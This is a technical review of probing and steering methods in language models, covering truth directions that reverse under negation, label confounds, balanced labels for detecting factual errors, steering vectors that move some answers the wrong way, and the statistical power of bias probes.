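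The balance between the two vectors changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7, h explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and g about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%. In the middle of the network g explained more than h, and the probes worked on negated statements too.

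The formula predicts this sequence. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, which happened to fall at the layer Bürger and colleagues chose. The best layer also depends on the task. For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities in a longer list lie in a given country, truth could be read only from later layers.

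*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes the same two directions from class means in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a separate test, a single axis found without training reached an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a trained linear probe. A linear probe also scores along only one direction, so the gap is not evidence of a second truth direction. The trained probe may cancel more noise, as Fisher's discriminant does. In the same test, picking the best layer with shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of 0.588, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

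A researcher can test a truth probe for this problem by running it on negated versions of its training statements at several layers. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe relies on a strong cue whose relation to truth reverses under negation, whereas 0.5 could also mean that the probe detects no cue at all.

### Labels that come with other cues

A cue enters the mean difference whenever it is more common in one class than in the other, and it can cause errors even if that association does not reverse in new data. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained logistic probes to detect gender on data where they had made gender correlate with whether a sentence was about a profession or a personality trait. On balanced test data, the AUROC fell from 0.699 with no training correlation to 0.615 at a correlation of 0.8, although each figure comes from a single draw of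 the data.

Answers to questions have many such cues, including length and phrasing. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) designed labels that these cues alone don't predict. They had three small models answer trivia questions, then appended "True" or "False" to each answer. The probe has to detect whether the appended word matches the answer's correctness. Correct and incorrect answers are paired with each word in equal numbers, so neither the answer nor the appended word predicts the label on its own.

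An additive model shows what a mean difference can use here. Let u be the effect of a correct answer, including any cues that accompany correctness, v the effect of the word "True", and w the extra effect when the word matches the answer's correctness. A wrong answer, the word "False" and a mismatch have the effects −u, −v and −w.

| Answer | Appended word | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
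| Correct | "True" | Agree | u + v + w |
| Wrong | "False" | Agree | −u − v + w |
| Correct | "False" | Disagree | u − v − w |
| Wrong | "True" | Disagree | −u + v − w |

The class means are w and −w, so the answer cues in u cancel and the mean difference is 2w. But if the model has not computed the agreement by this layer, w is zero and the class means are equal. The four groups then form the XOR arrangement, in which no linear probe can separate the classes, however clearly the model represents correctness along u.

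Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes only on the TriviaQA dataset and tested them on new TriviaQA questions and two other datasets. The non-linear probe was a neural network with three hidden layers. The table gives the AUROC.

| Test data and probe | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, non-linear | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, Fisher's discriminant | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
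| HaluEval, non-linear | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| HaluEval, Fisher's discriminant | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| HaluEval, mean difference | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| PopQA, non-linear | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| PopQA, Fisher's discriminant | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| PopQA, mean difference | not significant | 0.59 | 0.67 |

On TriviaQA, the non-linear probe's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than that of Fisher's discriminant. A badly estimated covariance does not explain this gap, because the training sets had between 643,000 and 1.2 million examples, and tuning the shrinkage changed the discriminant's AUROC by at most 0.01. Estimating the covariance from only 20,000 examples, by contrast, had lowered its AUROC by 0.05 in Llama and 0.03 in Qwen.

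The mean difference won only once, with Qwen on PopQA. It had scored 0.54 on the TriviaQA validation data, so nobody would have chosen it in advance. PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things, and 16% of Qwen's responses were requests for clarification, which the automatic marking counted as wrong. Bhandari and colleagues note that such responses were rare in the training data. The win may therefore reflect how the probes treat an unfamiliar kind of response more than how well they detect errors.

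### Whether simple probes suffice

Lee, Seo and Lim had found that a neural network improved on logistic regression by at most 0.002. Their labels marked each answer as correct or hallucinated, so a linear probe could use everything in u, whereas Bhandari and colleagues' labels leave it only w. The same model could therefore produce both results. The mean difference's weak validation scores, from 0.54 to 0.66, fit the idea that w is small.

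All the scores are much lower than Lee and colleagues' best average of 0.95. The labels do not explain the gap, because the non-linear probe still reached only 0.62 to 0.77 on TriviaQA when Bhandari and colleagues trained it on ordinary correct-or-wrong labels. They used smaller models, and the models wrote their own answers, which probably makes errors harder to detect than in a dataset of prepared answers.

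The non-linear probe's lead isn't clear evidence of a richer truth signal either. As Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may compute the XOR itself by combining u with v, and u includes the answer cues. If correct answers tend to be shorter, for example, a non-linear probe can learn to predict agreement when a short answer precedes "True" or a long one precedes "False". Balancing the labels prevents only linear probes from using this shortcut.

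Results on other datasets are some evidence against such shortcuts. The non-linear probe trained on the four groups beat the one trained on ordinary labels in five of six tests on HaluEval and PopQA, by up to 0.11. But the two probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. A fairer test would train linear and non-linear probes on both kinds of label at the same token. It should also include a non-linear baseline that gets only the answer's length, its style and the appended word, since a linear baseline would score 0.5 by design.

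The non-linear probe needed the most directions on the least familiar data. Bhandari and colleagues kept only the directions along which Gemma's activations were largest and retrained the probe on them. With 16 of the 2,304 directions, it retained 72% of its advantage over guessing on TriviaQA but found no significant signal on PopQA, where it needed about 256. A researcher who chose the number of directions using TriviaQA alone could easily keep too few for less familiar data.

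### When steering moves answers the wrong way

A mean difference can be accurate on average but describe few individual examples. Suppose a behaviour changes half of the activations by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3). The average change is (1, 0), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with either change. Steering along it leaves out most of the change in each example.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for this problem in 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each training example was a question with two possible answers, only one of which matched the behaviour. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations for the two answers. Steering made the desired answer more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

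Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual differences pointed the same way as their average. It also worked better where the two sets of activations overlapped less along the mean difference. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, because they cancelled more when averaged. If all the differences for a behaviour have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least.

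A researcher can calculate both measures with little compute before any steering, but should measure the overlap on examples not used for the average. Braun also projected the activations onto Fisher's direction and found no overlap, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. With 1,000 training examples and 4,096 measurements per example, a linear rule can separate the training data perfectly whatever the labels are.

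Agreement among the differences is also a poor guide to choosing a prompt format. Braun compared seven formats and found that their steering vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. When the prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and left out the answer, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough to estimate the vector closely, but steering was no more reliable. This may be because the same instruction adds nearly the same vector to every prompt, so some of the agreement comes from the instruction.

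Braun tested how many examples a direction needs by comparing vectors from subsets of the data with the vector from all 500 pairs. For most behaviours, 100 pairs gave a cosine above 0.9. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the full set includes the subset. If the differences were pure noise, vectors from two subsets with no pairs in common would have a cosine near 0, but a subset of n pairs out of N would have an expected cosine of about √(n/N) with the full set, or 0.45 for 100 out of 500.

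### A weak signal or too little data

A probe can also score badly because few of the texts contain anything to detect. Hai and Li studied probes for gender, race, religion and age in six language models. When every sentence contained an explicit marker, such as "man" or "woman", the AUROC rounded to 1.000 for all 24 combinations of attribute and model. When only 30% of 300 sentences contained a marker and the rest had random labels, the AUROC fell to 0.67–0.73.

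Their formula for the best possible AUROC follows from drawing one positive and one negative sentence at random. Let α be the share of sentences with a marker and s the Mahalanobis distance between the two marked classes, with unmarked sentences centred halfway between them. Then

AUROC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences have a marker, only one does, or neither does. When s is large, both values of Φ are close to 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − α)²/2. For α = 0.3 this is 0.755, slightly above the measured scores. The AUROC is therefore low because only some of the texts have markers, and the models represent the markers very clearly. A perfect score on marked sentences can't be used to rank models, because any s above about 4 produces a perfect score.

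If the assumptions hold, the limit given by the formula also applies to non-linear probes. In 72 comparisons on real activations with 300 sentences, two non-linear methods had lower median AUROCs than the linear probe, by 0.015 for a small neural network and 0.068 for a kernel classifier. This is compatible with Bhandari and colleagues' finding, because their network had thousands of times as many examples and a label that partly required multiplication.

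Before interpreting a low score, a researcher can calculate what the test could have detected. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUROC on n₁ positive and n₀ negative held-out examples has a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀))

With 50 sentences in each class, the AUROC of a classifier at chance has a standard deviation of 0.058. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true AUROC must be about 0.64. Even markers that separate the classes perfectly must appear in about 16% of the sentences to produce that AUROC. With 400 sentences in total, the required AUROC falls to 0.57 and the required share of sentences to 7.5%. Below these limits, Hai and Li recommend reporting the test as "underpowered" instead of calling the model unbiased. They also found that pooling scores from cross-validation increases the standard deviation by up to a third,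 so they multiply it by 1.4 to be safe.

Counting markers can understate the signal, because text without markers is not always neutral. Hai and Li applied the gender probes to sentences that described occupations but contained no gender words. The probes separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. A direction built from "man" and "woman" therefore also picks up stereotypes about jobs.

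### Similar scores from different directions

A good score on data from another source is stronger evidence than a good score on held-out examples from the same source, but it does not prove that two probes detect the same thing. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information, using questions from either Twitter or Reddit. Probes trained on one site's questions reached an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other's.

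The directions from the two sites nevertheless had cosines of only about 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues also ranked the same texts with each direction and compared the top fifths of the two rankings. The number of texts in both lists, divided by the number in at least one, was often below 0.2. A ratio of 0.2 means that a third of each list also appears in the other, while two random lists would share a fifth.

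In Qwen3-32B, the mean difference computed from Reddit texts gave its highest scores to long arguments built around rhetorical questions. The mean difference from Twitter gave higher scores to brief interjections such as "Wait, what?" Among the Reddit texts, its second-highest score went to a passage that human annotators had marked as a genuine request for information. Even on a single site, the mean difference and logistic regression could have similar AUROCs but share few of their top texts. A researcher who uses a probe to find the clearest examples of a concept should read the top-ranked texts, because the AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative examples.

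Both directions may partly measure text length. The ten or so Reddit texts that scored highest on the Reddit direction averaged 189 tokens, and those that scored highest on the Twitter direction averaged 126, both more than twice the overall average of 59. Yao and colleagues use the gap between 189 and 126 as evidence that the Reddit direction responds to wider context. The AUROC of length alone, an obvious baseline, would show how much length could contribute.

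Some of the disagreement between the directions may also be estimation noise, since the Reddit training set has only 384 examples. A split-half comparison can measure this noise. It splits each dataset in two, computes a direction from each half, and takes the cosine between the two directions, giving a for one dataset and b for the other. If the errors are independent and perpendicular to the true directions, and the true directions are identical, then directions from halves of different datasets have an expected cosine of about √(ab). If a and b are both 0.4, a cosine of 0.4 between halves of different datasets is no evidence that the true directions differ, but if a and b are both 0.85, it implies that the true directions have a cosine of only about 0.47.
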